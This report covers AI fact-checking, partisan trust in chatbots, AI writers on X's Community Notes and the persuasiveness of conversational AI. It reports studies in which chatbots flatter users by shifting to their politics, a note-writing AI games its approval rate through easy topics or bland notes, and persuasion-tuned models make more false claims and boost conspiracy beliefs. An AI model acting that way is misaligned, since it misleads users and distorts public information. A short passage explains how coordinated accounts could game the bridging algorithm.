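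What an operator can do depends on whether people distrust the AI mainly out of reasonable doubt or to defend their own side. Reasonable doubt should shrink when people can check how a system works. *Can professional or AI fact-checking protect trust in journalism?* (2026), an experiment with 526 people, supports this. Explaining the fact-checking process narrowed the gap between partisans in how credible they found the fact-checker. If Martin is defending his side, an explanation will help less, and he may only listen to a different messenger.

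### When the bot's name is enough

Some AI products already have a political reputation. *@Grok Is This True?* analyses 1,671,841 English-language requests in which users asked Grok or Perplexity to check posts on X between February and September 2025. These made up 7.6% of all interactions with the two bots. According to the news site Indicator, the question in the study's title was the most common message to Grok in the six months after X built it into the platform.

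People who asked Grok for fact-checks were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, while people who asked Perplexity were more likely to be Democrats. Even so, both bots were more likely to rate posts by Republicans inaccurate, and users from both parties were more likely to ask about those posts.

When both bots rated a post, they agreed 52.6% of the time. Grok's poor match with human fact-checkers came partly from the public version of the bot. When the researchers used Grok through its API, it agreed with the fact-checkers more often, and its agreement rate was no longer significantly different from the rate at which the fact-checkers agreed with each other.

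In the study's experiment with 1,592 Americans, the bots' fact-checks improved beliefs about as much as professional fact-checks did in other research. Democrats and Republicans responded differently when they knew that Grok had written the fact-check, but not when they knew it was Perplexity. Nobody had warned participants about bias, so Grok's name alone apparently caused the split, probably because people associate it with its owner, Elon Musk. Knowing only that an AI wrote something seems to matter much less. In the survey experiment that Hedrih described, labeling policy messages "AI-generated" did not make them less persuasive.

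Grok's reputation is a poor guide to its answers. According to Free Systems, participants in Westwood, Grimmer and Hall's study of perceived slant judged Grok the most left-wing, although the Polarization Research Lab's account of the same study describes OpenAI's models as the most slanted. *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?*, published by the Brookings Institution, a US think tank, tested chatbots with two political quizzes. Grok had moved noticeably to the right on one since an earlier test, but the other classed it as an "establishment liberal".

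### Fact-checkers that lean on purpose

In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, He, Horne and Nevo (2026) built two bots with real political slants. One searched only left-leaning news outlets and was instructed to reflect left-leaning principles, while the other used right-leaning outlets and principles. Both ran on GPT-5.1, opened with a verdict of true, false or unverifiable, and cited established fact-checkers such as Snopes where possible. Participants saw examples of each bot's outlets before using it, and coloured badges marked the leaning of every source.

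The 705 American participants rated their trust in eight political headlines on a five-point scale, questioned a bot about each headline, and then rated their trust in the headline again. In the first experiment, 412 people used both bots, each for half the headlines. In the second, 293 people chose one bot.

| Headline and verdict | Change in trust, both bots used | Change in trust, bot chosen |
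|---|---|---|
| True headline, bot says true | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| False headline, bot says false | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| True headline, bot says false | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| False headline, bot says true | +0.45 | +0.27 |

Correct verdicts usually worked even when the bot seemed politically distant. The exception was in the first experiment, where confirming true headlines that were awkward for the participant's side raised trust in those headlines less if the bot seemed politically distant than if it seemed closer to the middle. He and colleagues found no such pattern for false headlines.

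The bots were also persuasive when they were wrong. When a bot wrongly called a true headline false, people's trust in that headline fell about as much as a correct verdict would have raised it. Accuracy therefore matters more than political fit. The left-leaning bot recognised 88% to 91% of true headlines, and the right-leaning one recognised 80% to 86%.

These results seem to conflict with the 28% loss, but the situations differed. DiGiuseppe and Robison told people about a hidden bias against their side, then had the chatbot argue against one of their beliefs. The study by He and colleagues showed participants where each bot got its information, and most of them probably had little stake in the headlines. Both bots also drew on the same fact-checkers, so their slant was mostly in tone and choice of sources. The experiments had no group that rated the headlines twice without using a bot,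 so some of the change may come from rereading the headlines or guessing what the researchers wanted.

### Do AI corrections reach Republicans better?

In a 2019 survey, 70% of US Republicans said that fact-checkers tend to favour one side, so an AI might seem fairer to them. In *The effects of different fact-checking interventions on engagement with political misinformation*, Hegemann tested this on 1,450 Republicans in September 2025. They saw a simulated Facebook-like feed with posts endorsing real statements by Trump, most of them misleading. Some posts had a correction attributed to fact-checkers, other users or AI.

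Participants who engaged with at least one post had a 57.5% probability of liking, sharing or commenting on a misleading post when it had no label. Labels from AI reduced this by 2.3 percentage points, and labels from other users reduced it by 2.1. Labels from fact-checkers reduced it by 1.0 point, which was not statistically significant. The 1.3-point difference between AI and fact-checker labels held up in several further checks. In *AI fact-checks may be the best way to reduce Republicans' engagement* (2025), Hegemann suggests that Republicans may see AI as less biased, but the experiment did not measure this.

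University of Colorado Boulder's *AI fact‑checking works, but mostly for progressives* (2026) describes two experiments with 370 social media users in the United States and Britain. AI fact-checks reduced belief in false news more than human ones did, but mainly among progressives. Conservatives reacted about the same to both. In a study of 526 people, attributing a fact-check to AI did not make it more effective. *Perceiving AI intervention does not compromise the persuasive effect of fact-checking* (2024), based on three experiments with 3,978 people, reports that knowing that AI was involved sometimes made fact-checks seem less politically biased to Republicans. The fact-checks worked whether or not readers believed AI had helped.

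AI may therefore have a small advantage among Republicans, but not a reliable one. The advantage would also be easy to lose if it depends on people believing that AI is outside politics, a belief that DiGiuseppe and Robison's warnings undermined.

### Outside the United States

The experiments that manipulated suspicion or named a bot were all American, and there is much less evidence from elsewhere. People in other countries do use these systems for politics. In a survey of 2,499 adults around the UK's 2024 general election, the UK's AI Security Institute found that 32% of chatbot users, or 13% of eligible voters, had asked a chatbot for information relevant to their vote. X users turned to Grok during the 2025 war between Israel and Iran, but DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) reported poor results. The Indian fact-checking site Alt News observed in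 *You know nothing, Grok* that Grok almost always copies the user's tone and language, which may be part of its appeal.

American party rivalry is a weak guide to groups with a recent history of violence. The Ethiopian page administrators whom Chala interviewed described rival groups using platform rules against each other. People in that position could have much stronger reasons than an American Republican to reject a bot they linked to the other side, so the 28% figure is not a reliable estimate for them.

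### A bot for each side

If people distrust the other side's AI, each community could be given one that shares its outlook. Martin might accept the police figures from a bot that also opposed the hostel. Andrew Hall, who co-wrote the study of perceived slant, told the Stanford Graduate School of Business that separate models would lower the stakes, because no company would seem to dictate values to everyone. He also asked whether hearing only what they already believe would be good for people.

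In *Don't Let AI Choose Your Politics For You*, Hall proposes that chatbots offer political perspectives openly. A chatbot could give a neutral answer and then offer a choice of declared perspectives, show several perspectives side by side, or let users pick one beforehand from a marketplace. Political groups could write their own personas, which would reduce the risk of caricature. Hall mainly objects to silent personalisation, in which the model guesses a user's politics and adjusts its answers without saying so. Hall discloses consulting income from Meta, which builds AI models.

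People would probably use bots that share their politics. When He and colleagues offered a choice, 88.8% of liberals picked the left-leaning bot and 64.2% of conservatives picked the right-leaning one. It is less clear whether such a bot would persuade them better. DiGiuseppe and Robison found that ChatGPT was less persuasive when people were told it was biased against their party. They never told anyone that it favoured their own party, so their result does not imply a matching gain in that case.

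The closest test is *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (Kim, Seckin and colleagues, 2026), in which 1,983 Americans discussed a political issue of their choice with a chatbot. The bot posed as a member of their own party or the other one, and either agreed or disagreed with them. Compared with people whose own party's bot agreed with them, those whose own party's bot disagreed did not significantly change their position. The gap between how warmly they felt towards the two parties shrank by about 7%, mainly because they felt colder towards their own. A bot from the other party that agreed with them reduced the gap by about 11%, mainly by warming their feelings towards that party. Almost all the differences had disappeared when the researchers asked again at least four weeks later. Participants also found the conversations that defied their expectations less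 satisfying. The discussions were mostly about policy rather than fact, so a bot from someone's own party might still do better at correcting a factual claim, such as a burglary figure.

A chatbot that represents the opposing party can also be useful if people approach it with curiosity. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), 500 people spent ten minutes learning about environmental policy from a chatbot playing a typical supporter of the opposing party. Afterwards, they estimated that party's views more accurately and rated the party 4.3 points warmer on a 100-point scale.

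Brookings tested two partisan bots already on the market, with worrying results. Arya, from the conservative social network Gab, gave conservative answers to almost everything, but when the researchers asked it each of 80 questions three times, its answers varied on 42.5% of them. Truth Search, from Trump's Truth Social, cited only a handful of outlets, all of them conservative and often barely relevant, yet its quiz answers came out left of centre. A community that adopted Truth Search for its sources would get answers that seemed to match its outlook but mostly didn't.

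### Flattery and fragmentation

A bot that shares Martin's outlook only helps if it still corrects him, but general-purpose chatbots already tend to shift towards the user's views. In *AI Pandering*, LLMs played people with different politics who talked to chatbots about immigration, elections and vaccines without stating their ideology. The chatbots shifted towards the user's initial view in 60% to 90% of conversations. They also recommended different news sources to different users and expressed different levels of confidence in the same facts.

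A user's stated identity can have a larger effect. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) covers six models and 500 survey questions on which Democrats and Republicans differ. When the user gave no introduction, the models' answers were closer to Democrats' on 70% to 77% of the questions. When the user began by identifying as a conservative Republican, the share fell to between 14% and 43%. In *Framing the Narrative* (2026), a stated ideology affected every model's answers more than any other personal detail tested.

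Newer systems can do this without a reminder because they store facts about the user. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) tested six models, including GPT-6 Astra. When the memory listed the user as a Republican, the first three sources cited moved to the right. The shift was about as large as swapping one left-leaning source for a right-leaning one in every fifth answer. It was statistically significant for only two models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol.

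Users may reward flattery from a chatbot even if they disapprove of it. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) cites research in which people trusted and preferred chatbots that flattered them. Yet according to *Designed to Agree*, people surveyed across 70 countries said they wanted more challenge and correction from AI. Hall reports that Democrats preferred left-leaning answers to right-leaning ones and Republicans the reverse, but that both liked neutral answers best. A company that tuned a community's bot to what users liked in the moment could make it worse at correcting them.

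Such tuning could also make bots' answers diverge when nobody intends it. *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 1,884 Americans chose between AI systems. Republicans were more likely to choose Grok and Democrats to choose Claude, even when the researchers paid them for accurate answers. Törnberg and colleagues then trained pairs of identical open models on simulated feedback, 90% of it from Democrats for one copy and 90% from Republicans for the other. On 160 new questions that divide the parties, the two copies gave different answers 12% to 41% of the time, depending on the model.

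In one simulation, people choose a model, which then learns from their feedback. Each model has a political position z, from −1 on the left to 1 on the right, and after every round it moves to z + η(f − z) − λz. Here f is the average position in its users' feedback, η is how strongly the model responds to that feedback, and λ is how strongly the developer pulls it back to the centre. With a fixed audience, the model settles at ηf / (η + λ). In the main simulation η was 0.05 and λ was 0.01, which puts the model five-sixths of the way from the centre to its audience. Raising λ to 0.05 leaves it halfway. But the audience changes as people move to whichever model is politically closer to them, and small initial differences can grow.

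This is only a warning about a possible process. The 90/10 split was deliberately extreme, the trained models were small, and no experiment has shown that people would switch models because of the differences such training produces. People across the political spectrum share the concern. The conservative Manhattan Institute, for example, also warns that AI systems with differing politics could deepen polarization.

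Developers could prevent much of the drift by pooling feedback from all groups. In a small test with one model, full pooling cut the share of differing answers from 31.9% to 3.8%. Törnberg and colleagues point out that developers who pool feedback still face a political choice about whose preferences define the common standard. If every user's rating counted equally, the refugees in Martin's town could be outvoted on which remarks about them deserve a reply.

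## Can approval from opposing groups decide which AI corrections appear?

If every rating of a correction counts equally, the larger group decides which corrections appear. Community Notes avoids this by requiring approval from people who usually disagree, a method known as bridging. Since September 2025, the same rule has applied to notes written by AI. Readers therefore do not have to trust the AI that wrote a correction if they trust the raters who approved it.

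### How the algorithm scores a note

Contributors rate a note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). Stefan Wojcik and colleagues at Twitter, as X was then called, described the scoring method in *Birdwatch* (2022), which takes its title from the system's original name. X publishes the code and the ratings. According to *Community Notes by X*, an online explainer, the algorithm models each rating as the sum of four terms:

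rᵤₙ ≈ μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ

Here rᵤₙ is the rating that rater u gives note n. The other symbols are:

- μ, a general average for all ratings
- iᵤ, the rater's leniency, or how much more generous this rater is than others
- iₙ, the note's own helpfulness
- fᵤ, the rater's viewpoint, and fₙ, the note's viewpoint. Their product is positive when the two match and negative when they clash.

The algorithm searches for the values that bring the predicted ratings closest to the actual ones. It receives no information about the raters' politics. If some people keep approving the notes that others reject, it places the two groups at opposite ends of the viewpoint scale.

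A note appears when iₙ passes a threshold, which is 0.40 in the basic case according to X's documentation. Approval from only one side raises the viewpoint term more than it raises iₙ.

Suppose two contributors write notes on Martin's claim that burglaries doubled. Note A calls it a racist lie and cites the police figures. Note B gives only the figures, with a link. The raters are 90 supporters of the hostel, with a viewpoint of −1, and 10 opponents, with a viewpoint of +1. The general average is 0.2, and no rater is unusually lenient.

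| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating from 90 supporters | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Average rating from 10 opponents | 0.0 | 0.7 |
| Average of all 100 ratings | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Note's viewpoint, fₙ | −0.5 | 0 |
| Note's helpfulness, iₙ | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Result | Not shown | Shown |

For Note A, the supporters' ratings require 0.2 + iₙ − fₙ = 1, and the opponents' ratings require 0.2 + iₙ + fₙ = 0, so iₙ = 0.3 and fₙ = −0.5. A simple average would have favoured Note A, because supporters outnumber opponents. In this example, iₙ equals the midpoint between the two sides' averages minus the general average, so the size of each side makes no difference.

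In the full system, a note also effectively needs about ten ratings before it can appear, and a separate filter holds back notes whose early ratings split sharply by viewpoint. X says that the notes do not represent its views and that its staff cannot edit them.

### How AI writers get their notes rated

In *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026) describe how X admits AI writers. They run Community Notes at SpaceXAI, the company behind X, so they are reporting on their own product.

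Anyone can apply to run an AI writer. The AI writer first submits 50 practice notes, which software checks for working links, abuse and opinionated language. After that, the number of notes it can submit each day depends on its hit rate. This is the number of its notes that raters approved minus the number they rejected, divided by the total number of its recent notes that count. A hit rate of 10% allows 50 notes a day, and 20% allows 500. AI writers can only pick X posts from lists of those on which users have requested a note or asked something like "@grok is this true?"

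X's own AI writer is the largest. If enough users questioned Martin's post, a model would usually estimate whether a note on it was likely to win approval. If it was, two versions of Grok would research the claim and draft up to three notes each. One version has extra training on what contributors found helpful in the past. Other models would then discard drafts that seemed unnecessary, badly sourced or unlikely to succeed. Once a note was up for rating, another model would check its ratings every minute and could delete it after as few as three ratings if it seemed likely to fail.

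In June 2026, this writer wrote 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those that appeared, but used only 22% of the ratings. The number of notes appearing each day, from humans and AI together, grew by 86% between the start of September 2025 and late September 2026. Humans still filled gaps that the software left. Of the posts that ended up with a visible note, 30% had only human proposals and 42% had only AI ones.

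*How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) describes Collaborative Notes, which X introduced in February 2026. Grok drafts a note, and contributors improve it by rating it and suggesting changes. This takes volunteers less effort than writing a note from scratch.

### AI and human notes on the same posts

The best independent test is Li and Bakker's *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026). They built an AI writer and ran it on X from November 2025 to January 2026. Grok gathered evidence, and GPT-5-mini decided whether a post needed a note and, if so, wrote it. The model wrote no note for 36% of the posts, mostly because they did not seem misleading. The AI writer published 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts. People wrote 1,332 notes on the same set of posts, and all the notes together received 108,169 ratings from 42,521 contributors.

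Raters in the political centre scored the AI notes about 10 points higher than human notes on a 100-point scale, but this advantage shrank towards both extremes. Li and Bakker's main model puts the advantage, as a fraction of the scale, at 0.104 − 0.087f − 0.190f², where f is the rater's viewpoint and positive values lean right. Beyond about f = 0.55, the model predicts higher ratings for human notes. When Li and Bakker instead sorted raters into three groups, the advantage was about 10 points among neutral and left-leaning raters but only about 1 point among right-leaning ones. AI notes were therefore more widely acceptable on average, but they gained least among right-leaning raters, whose approval a left-leaning correction would most need.

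Although the AI notes were rated better, fewer of them appeared, 13.07% compared with 18.02% of the human notes. Li and Bakker attribute this mainly to timing. Their AI writer could see a post only after enough users had flagged it, while people could write at once. On posts that had both kinds of note, 66% of the human notes came first. The typical human note received 51 ratings, and the typical AI note received 22.

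A note with few ratings is at a disadvantage because the algorithm pulls every helpfulness score towards zero, and only a large number of ratings can overcome that pull. In simplified form, if the ratings alone would give a score of s, the algorithm assigns s × n / (n + k), where n is the number of ratings and k is the strength of the pull. If s = 0.5 and, for illustration, k = 10, a note with 51 ratings scores 0.42 and appears, but with only 22 ratings it would score 0.34 and not appear.

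To compare the notes on equal terms, Li and Bakker kept only the ratings from people who had rated every note on a post, and ran the scoring algorithm again. This left 13,721 ratings of 1,674 notes. The AI notes now had a significantly higher average helpfulness score, 0.21 compared with 0.18. More of them passed the threshold (2.40% compared with 1.89%) and fewer were rejected (0.90% compared with 1.39%), but neither difference was statistically significant. The pass rates were this low because the filtering had removed most of each note's ratings.

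The equal-exposure analysis suggests that people slightly preferred the AI notes, but it doesn't establish that more AI notes would have appeared if they had arrived earlier. When the same person rated an AI note and a human note on the same post, 71.0% of the comparisons were ties. The AI note was rated higher in 15.8% and the human note in 13.2%.

Raters, who can tag the reasons for their ratings, credited the AI notes with better sources and less biased language than human notes. But they were also more likely to say that no note was needed, giving this reason in 36.6% of their less favourable ratings of AI notes and 25.7% of those of human notes. The model often mistook jokes or opinions for factual claims. The AI notes' advantage over human notes was greatest on health and conspiracy theories, where good sources are plentiful, and close to zero on posts about AI-generated content.

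### Seven months of notes across X

Purnell (2026), in *AI Writers on Community Notes*, studied the whole system rather than one writer, covering 423,915 notes written between September 2025 and March 2026. Of these, 24 AI accounts wrote 31,464. The R Street Institute, a US think tank that favours free markets and limited government, published the study.

In these data, 18.0% of the AI notes and 8.9% of the human notes appeared. The comparison differs from Li and Bakker's, whose raw figures seem to contradict these. Purnell compares all the notes that humans and AI wrote, on whatever posts they chose. AI writers worked from lists of posts that users had already questioned, and they could only write notes calling a post misleading. Humans wrote about anything, including large numbers of cryptocurrency scams, and 17.6% of their notes said that the post was not misleading. Part of the AI writers'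 lead could therefore come from their choice of posts.

Purnell also calculates a "verdict success rate", the share of notes that raters approved among those they either approved or rejected. It was 88.8% for AI and 68.5% for humans. This measure leaves out notes that never received a verdict, which made up more than 70% of both AI and human notes. Some of these had too few ratings. The polarization filter blocked others because only one side supported them, so a note that fails to bridge the two sides may not count as a failure. A writer can also improve its rate by deleting weak notes before raters reject them, as X's own writer now does.

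The efficiency figures have a similar problem. AI notes received 304 ratings for each note that appeared, compared with 908 for human notes. Purnell projects that the 7,040 AI notes still short of ratings would yield about 6,193 more visible corrections if enough people rated them. The projection assumes that these notes are as good as the ones that reached a verdict, but people may have ignored many of them because they were unimportant.

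After submission, AI-written notes reached a verdict about as quickly as human-written ones. Among notes that reached a verdict, the median wait was 6.0 hours for those written by AI and 6.3 hours for those written by humans, a difference that could be due to chance. An AI can draft a note within minutes of Martin's post, but volunteers from both sides still have to rate it.

It is also unclear whether AI makes people less willing to take part in Community Notes. Purnell found that people kept writing between about 54,000 and 70,000 notes a month as AI output grew, which suggests that AI writers were adding to the supply. But this record begins in September 2025, months after people had started asking Grok to check posts, so it cannot show whether Grok had already drawn volunteers away. A person who gets an instant answer from a chatbot has less reason to write a note that may never appear.

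The study ends with policy recommendations that go well beyond its data. Purnell opposes European-style regulation of content moderation, wants federal law to override some state rules on AI, and wants to preserve Section 230, the US law that shields platforms from liability for what users post. Purnell argues in part that state rules would burden the individuals and small operators who ran the most productive AI writers, but acknowledges elsewhere in the study that the public data do not identify who ran the accounts. Seven accounts wrote about three quarters of the AI notes. Miller and colleagues report that by June 2026, X's own AI writer was producing most AI notes.

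This concentration could weaken trust in the system. Raters decide which notes appear, but a single company now drafts more than half of the notes they approve. Democrats and Republicans already respond differently to a fact-check when they know Grok wrote it. A critic could truthfully say that Elon Musk's AI writes most Community Notes, and some readers might then discount notes that people on their own side had approved.

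### Wording that both sides accept

To gain approval from opponents of the hostel, an AI can choose different facts or word the same facts differently. Feroz and Kunst (2026), in *Can AI Debias the News?*, tested the effect of wording alone. They used ten opinion headlines from MSNBC, a left-leaning American broadcaster, that conservatives had rated as especially untrustworthy.

In the first experiment, OpenAI's o3-mini replaced emotive words in headlines with milder ones, changing "attack" to "criticism", for example. The 176 conservative participants noticed no significant difference in bias and did not trust the reworded headlines more.

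In the second experiment, the model could rephrase whole sentences to suit a conservative readership. One original headline read "Trump's new attack on the Civil Rights Act is a license to discriminate". The new version attributed the claim of discrimination to critics of the order and also gave the order's stated purpose. This time conservatives found the edited headlines less biased, more trustworthy and more complete. The 172 liberal participants did not object to the changes and trusted the edited headlines slightly more.

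Feroz and Kunst also gave o3-mini each human participant's profile, including age, gender, race and attitudes, and asked it to answer as that person would. The table shows the average change among conservatives after editing, on seven-point scales.

| | Actual people | Simulated people |
|---|---|---|
| Trust, after word swaps | +0.05 (not significant) | +0.27 |
| Trust, after rephrasing | +0.37 | +0.54 |
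| Perceived bias, after word swaps | −0.09 (not significant) | −0.44 |
| Perceived bias, after rephrasing | −0.34 | −0.96 |

The simulation wrongly predicted that the word swaps would succeed, when they had no effect, and it overestimated the effects of rephrasing, which did work. Five other models, including GPT-5, were also wrong about the word swaps. Three of the six models predicted that liberals would react badly to the rephrased headlines, which did not happen. All six predicted that rephrasing would work better on people with a strong political identity, but political identity made no significant difference among the actual participants. The edits worked best on people who distrusted the media.

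These errors matter for the proposal in Purnell's study to add AI raters that represent different political outlooks, because volunteers cannot rate all the notes. The AI ratings would be labeled and count for less than human ones. But a simulated conservative that rates too generously would approve notes that actual conservatives reject. X could not correct the errors by subtracting a fixed amount from every simulated rating, because they differ by political group.

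Newer models than those in the experiments may predict people's ratings more accurately, and X's writer already screens its drafts with models trained on past ratings. However, someone would still have to check the predictions against human ratings whenever the topics or the writing changed. Martin's friends might accept a note because people who share their views could have blocked it and chose not to. They would not have that reason to accept a note based on a model's prediction of those people's ratings, even a perfect one, and they might be especially reluctant if the company that runs the model also wrote the note.

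### Approval is not accuracy

Opposing groups can share a false belief. If supporters and opponents of the hostel all believe a false rumour about the town's small Roma community, they could approve a note that repeats the rumour and reject one that corrects it. Even an accurate note may win approval by leaving information out. In a separate check of the rephrased headlines, conservative raters judged 38.1% of the time that the factual claims had changed, although the model was instructed to preserve them.

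Defenders of bridging can answer that people who disagree about most things tend not to make the same mistakes, and that they can check a note's sources. Miller and colleagues cite an earlier study that found 97% of the COVID-19 vaccine notes it examined were entirely accurate. But there are plenty of authoritative sources on vaccines, so that figure may not hold for notes about a fast-moving war or a local crime story.

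Higher approval also isn't evidence that AI notes are more accurate than human ones. In Li and Bakker's study, raters who had complaints about a note tagged it as incorrect about as often when an AI had written it (24.0%) as when a human had (22.6%). The AI notes' advantage was in sourcing and tone.

### Claims that divide people, and people the division leaves out

Notes are least likely to appear on the most divisive subjects. Purnell found that 22.2% of AI notes about celebrities and entertainment appeared, compared with 15.8% of those about politics and 13.2% of those about war and conflict. Only 5.7% of human notes on politics appeared, so AI may help on divisive subjects, although AI and human writers chose different posts, which affects this comparison too.

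Some AI notes are never written because a model predicts that they will fail. The largest list of posts that X gives AI writers included 73.4% of the posts on which a human-written note eventually appeared. After X's AI writer discarded the posts that seemed unpromising, the remaining list included 55.8%. The writer had therefore skipped about a quarter of the listed posts for which a person wrote a note acceptable to both sides. Not all of these posts were divisive, since the model also discards posts that too few people will see.

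According to *Community Notes by X*, the system's designers valued precision over recall, so they would rather miss a useful note than show a bad one. That is a reasonable choice for a label that appears under someone else's post, because a few partisan notes could discredit the rest. However, readers cannot tell whether a post without a note is accurate, unreviewed or too divisive for agreement. Missing notes are another reason to be cautious about the 2.3 ratio between Republicans' and Democrats' noted posts.

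Bridging also depends on which division the algorithm detects. The formula above has a single viewpoint scale, which on X mostly separates left from right. Leyla and the other refugees may include too few raters to influence that scale. Suppose a post uses a coded insult that only refugees recognise. Supporters and opponents of the hostel might all rate an explanatory note unnecessary. The algorithm would treat their agreement as consensus across the divide, even though the refugees, who understood the insult, had disagreed with both groups.

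X could add more viewpoint scales, or score notes separately for particular communities. In Ethiopia, for example, knowing whether raters lean left or right might not help much in identifying which ethnic groups distrust each other. Both changes would require enough ratings from the minority to detect its viewpoint. Someone would also have to decide which groups' disagreement could stop a note, which brings back the choices about neutrality that the algorithm seemed to avoid.

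A note is also poorly suited to Martin's remark about vermin, because the remark contains no statistic to correct and raters might well say that no note was needed. Approval across groups works better for selecting factual corrections than for selecting expressions of solidarity.

### Coordinated raters

Because a note needs approval from both sides, a small organised group can block one. In the earlier example, Note B had an average rating of 0.7 from 90 supporters and 10 opponents. Suppose five more accounts with the opponents' viewpoint rate it not helpful. The opponents' average falls to 0.47, the midpoint between the two sides' averages to 0.58, and the note's helpfulness to 0.38, just below the threshold. Five accounts out of 105 have removed the note, although the simple average of all ratings has only fallen from 0.70 to 0.67.

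A more patient group could rate notes for weeks as its opponents would, until the algorithm placed its accounts on the other side of the scale. The group could then make a one-sided note appear to have support from both sides.

X limits this risk by requiring contributors to have an established account and a verified phone number, and it publishes the ratings so that outsiders can look for suspicious patterns. Notes on popular posts also attract many more raters than the example has, so five accounts would matter less. But the weakness cannot be removed entirely, because any rule that protects the smaller side from being outvoted also makes membership of that side more valuable to an impostor. Ten opponents can stop 90 supporters from approving Note A for the same reason that a few fake opponents can stop Note B. AI agents that can run many convincing accounts would make such an attack easier.

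### Writers trained to please everyone

An AI writer on X has strong incentives to avoid controversy. If its hit rate falls from 20% to 10%, it loses 90% of its daily allowance of notes. It can raise the rate by writing better notes, but also by choosing easy subjects, such as fake celebrity photographs, or by leaving out a sentence that one side would dislike. X's AI writer also learns from past ratings, and it now writes a large share of the notes that people rate, so its future training could reinforce whatever style it already has.

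A note on Martin's post could become bland and raters might barely notice. A note saying "Burglary figures vary between towns" would offend nobody, but it wouldn't correct anything in the post. A rater might still mark it as somewhat helpful.

Li and Bakker's results are somewhat reassuring. Raters complained of missing key points in 38.4% of their less favourable ratings of AI notes and 39.0% of those of human notes, and they were about equally likely to credit both kinds of note with addressing the claim. But the AI that wrote those notes was not trained on Community Notes ratings. Its finished notes only passed through a quality filter that X had built from those ratings. The version of Grok that is trained on such ratings is more likely to become bland, and Miller and colleagues measure its success mainly by approval.

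X could test whether its AI writer's notes are bland by having people from both sides check a random sample for accuracy and for whether each note answers the post's main claim. The sample would need to include drafts the software discarded and notes it deleted after a few bad ratings, because a writer trained on approval would be most likely to drop accurate but unwelcome corrections at those two stages.

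## How persuasive is conversational AI, and does it work equally well for falsehoods?

A chatbot trained to persuade tends to support its case with more and more factual claims, and a larger share of them are wrong.

In the largest experiments, text conversations with AI lasting nine to fourteen minutes moved opinions on policy by roughly 9 to 14 points on a 100-point scale, more than champion debaters could. The same method works for falsehoods, and several widely used models raised people's belief in conspiracy theories about as effectively as they lowered it.

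### What makes a chatbot more persuasive?

Two large studies of political persuasion appeared in December 2025. One of them, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025, in *Science*), compared 19 LLMs on 707 political issues. Each of 76,977 adults in the UK rated a political statement from 0 to 100, talked with a model instructed to persuade them of a particular position, and rated the statement again. The persuasive effect is the difference from a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

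The researchers compared models of different sizes, trained some of them to persuade, changed their instructions, and gave some of them information about the participant. One kind of training taught the model to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations. The other used a separate "reward model", trained on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a reply would change someone's mind. At every turn, the chatbot wrote at least 12 possible replies and sent the one the reward model predicted would be most persuasive.

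| What the researchers changed | Extra persuasion (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Ten times more computing power used to build the model | 1.59 |
| Reward model, added to open models | 2.32 |
| Reward model, added to commercial models | 0.63 |
| Training to imitate persuasive conversations | 0.26 (not significant) |
| Instruction to give facts and evidence, compared with a plain instruction to persuade | 2.29 |
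| Information about the participant | 0.43 |

Differences in the companies' own training could matter even more. OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, although the two were about the same size. The reward model also raised the persuasive effect of a small open Llama model from about 6 points to about 9, level with the older GPT-4o. Models that small can run on a laptop, so a campaign or a propagandist does not need a large company's system to reach that level of persuasion.

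Two methods from political campaigning, moral reframing and deep canvassing, did worse than telling the model to be as persuasive as it could. Moral reframing presents a position in terms of the listener's own values, and deep canvassing relies on listening and exchanging experiences.

The small gain from personal information counts against the idea that AI will persuade mainly by exploiting what it knows about each person. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, also found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than generic ones. But even a chatbot that knows nothing about Martin can respond to what he has just written. Hackenburg and colleagues found that a conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model. Argyle and colleagues found no clear advantage for interaction, so Hackenburg's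 result may depend on the model or the kind of exchange.

### More claims, more errors

The changes that raised persuasion usually also raised the number of factual claims in the conversation (information density). Across instructions, each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The correlation was 0.76, but the 95% confidence interval was 0.05 to 0.99, so the strength of the link is uncertain. In a broader analysis, the number of claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasion between experimental conditions.

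Hackenburg and colleagues had a model with web search check 466,769 claims, after confirming that its scores were close to those of professional fact-checkers. It rated 81% of the claims as accurate. But accuracy often fell where persuasion rose. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was accurate in 62% of its claims when it was instructed to give facts, compared with 78% under other instructions. Its accuracy was also 12.5 percentage points lower than that of the less persuasive 2024 version. Adding the reward model to the open models lowered their accuracy by 2.2 points.

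The researchers estimate that a chatbot with every advantage they tested would move opinions by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.5 points among people who started out opposed. It would make 22.1 claims per conversation, 29.7% of them inaccurate. The average chatbot in the study made 5.6 claims, 16% of them inaccurate. The most persuasive version would therefore make about seven times as many false claims as the average chatbot and about three times as many true ones.

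The models may make false claims because they are asked for so many facts. In Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, David Rand, who worked on both December studies, says that if you need enough facts "you eventually are going to run out of good ones". Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether falsehoods help by telling a large Llama model to use invented information. The model was no more persuasive than when it was told to give facts as usual, but the test was weak because the share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points.

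Among open models that had all received the same training, the larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate. Training on persuasive conversations raised the accuracy of models' claims by 4.9 percentage points without significantly changing how persuasive they were. A trade-off between persuasion and accuracy appeared when developers or operators pushed a model of a given size to be more convincing.

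### Voters in three countries

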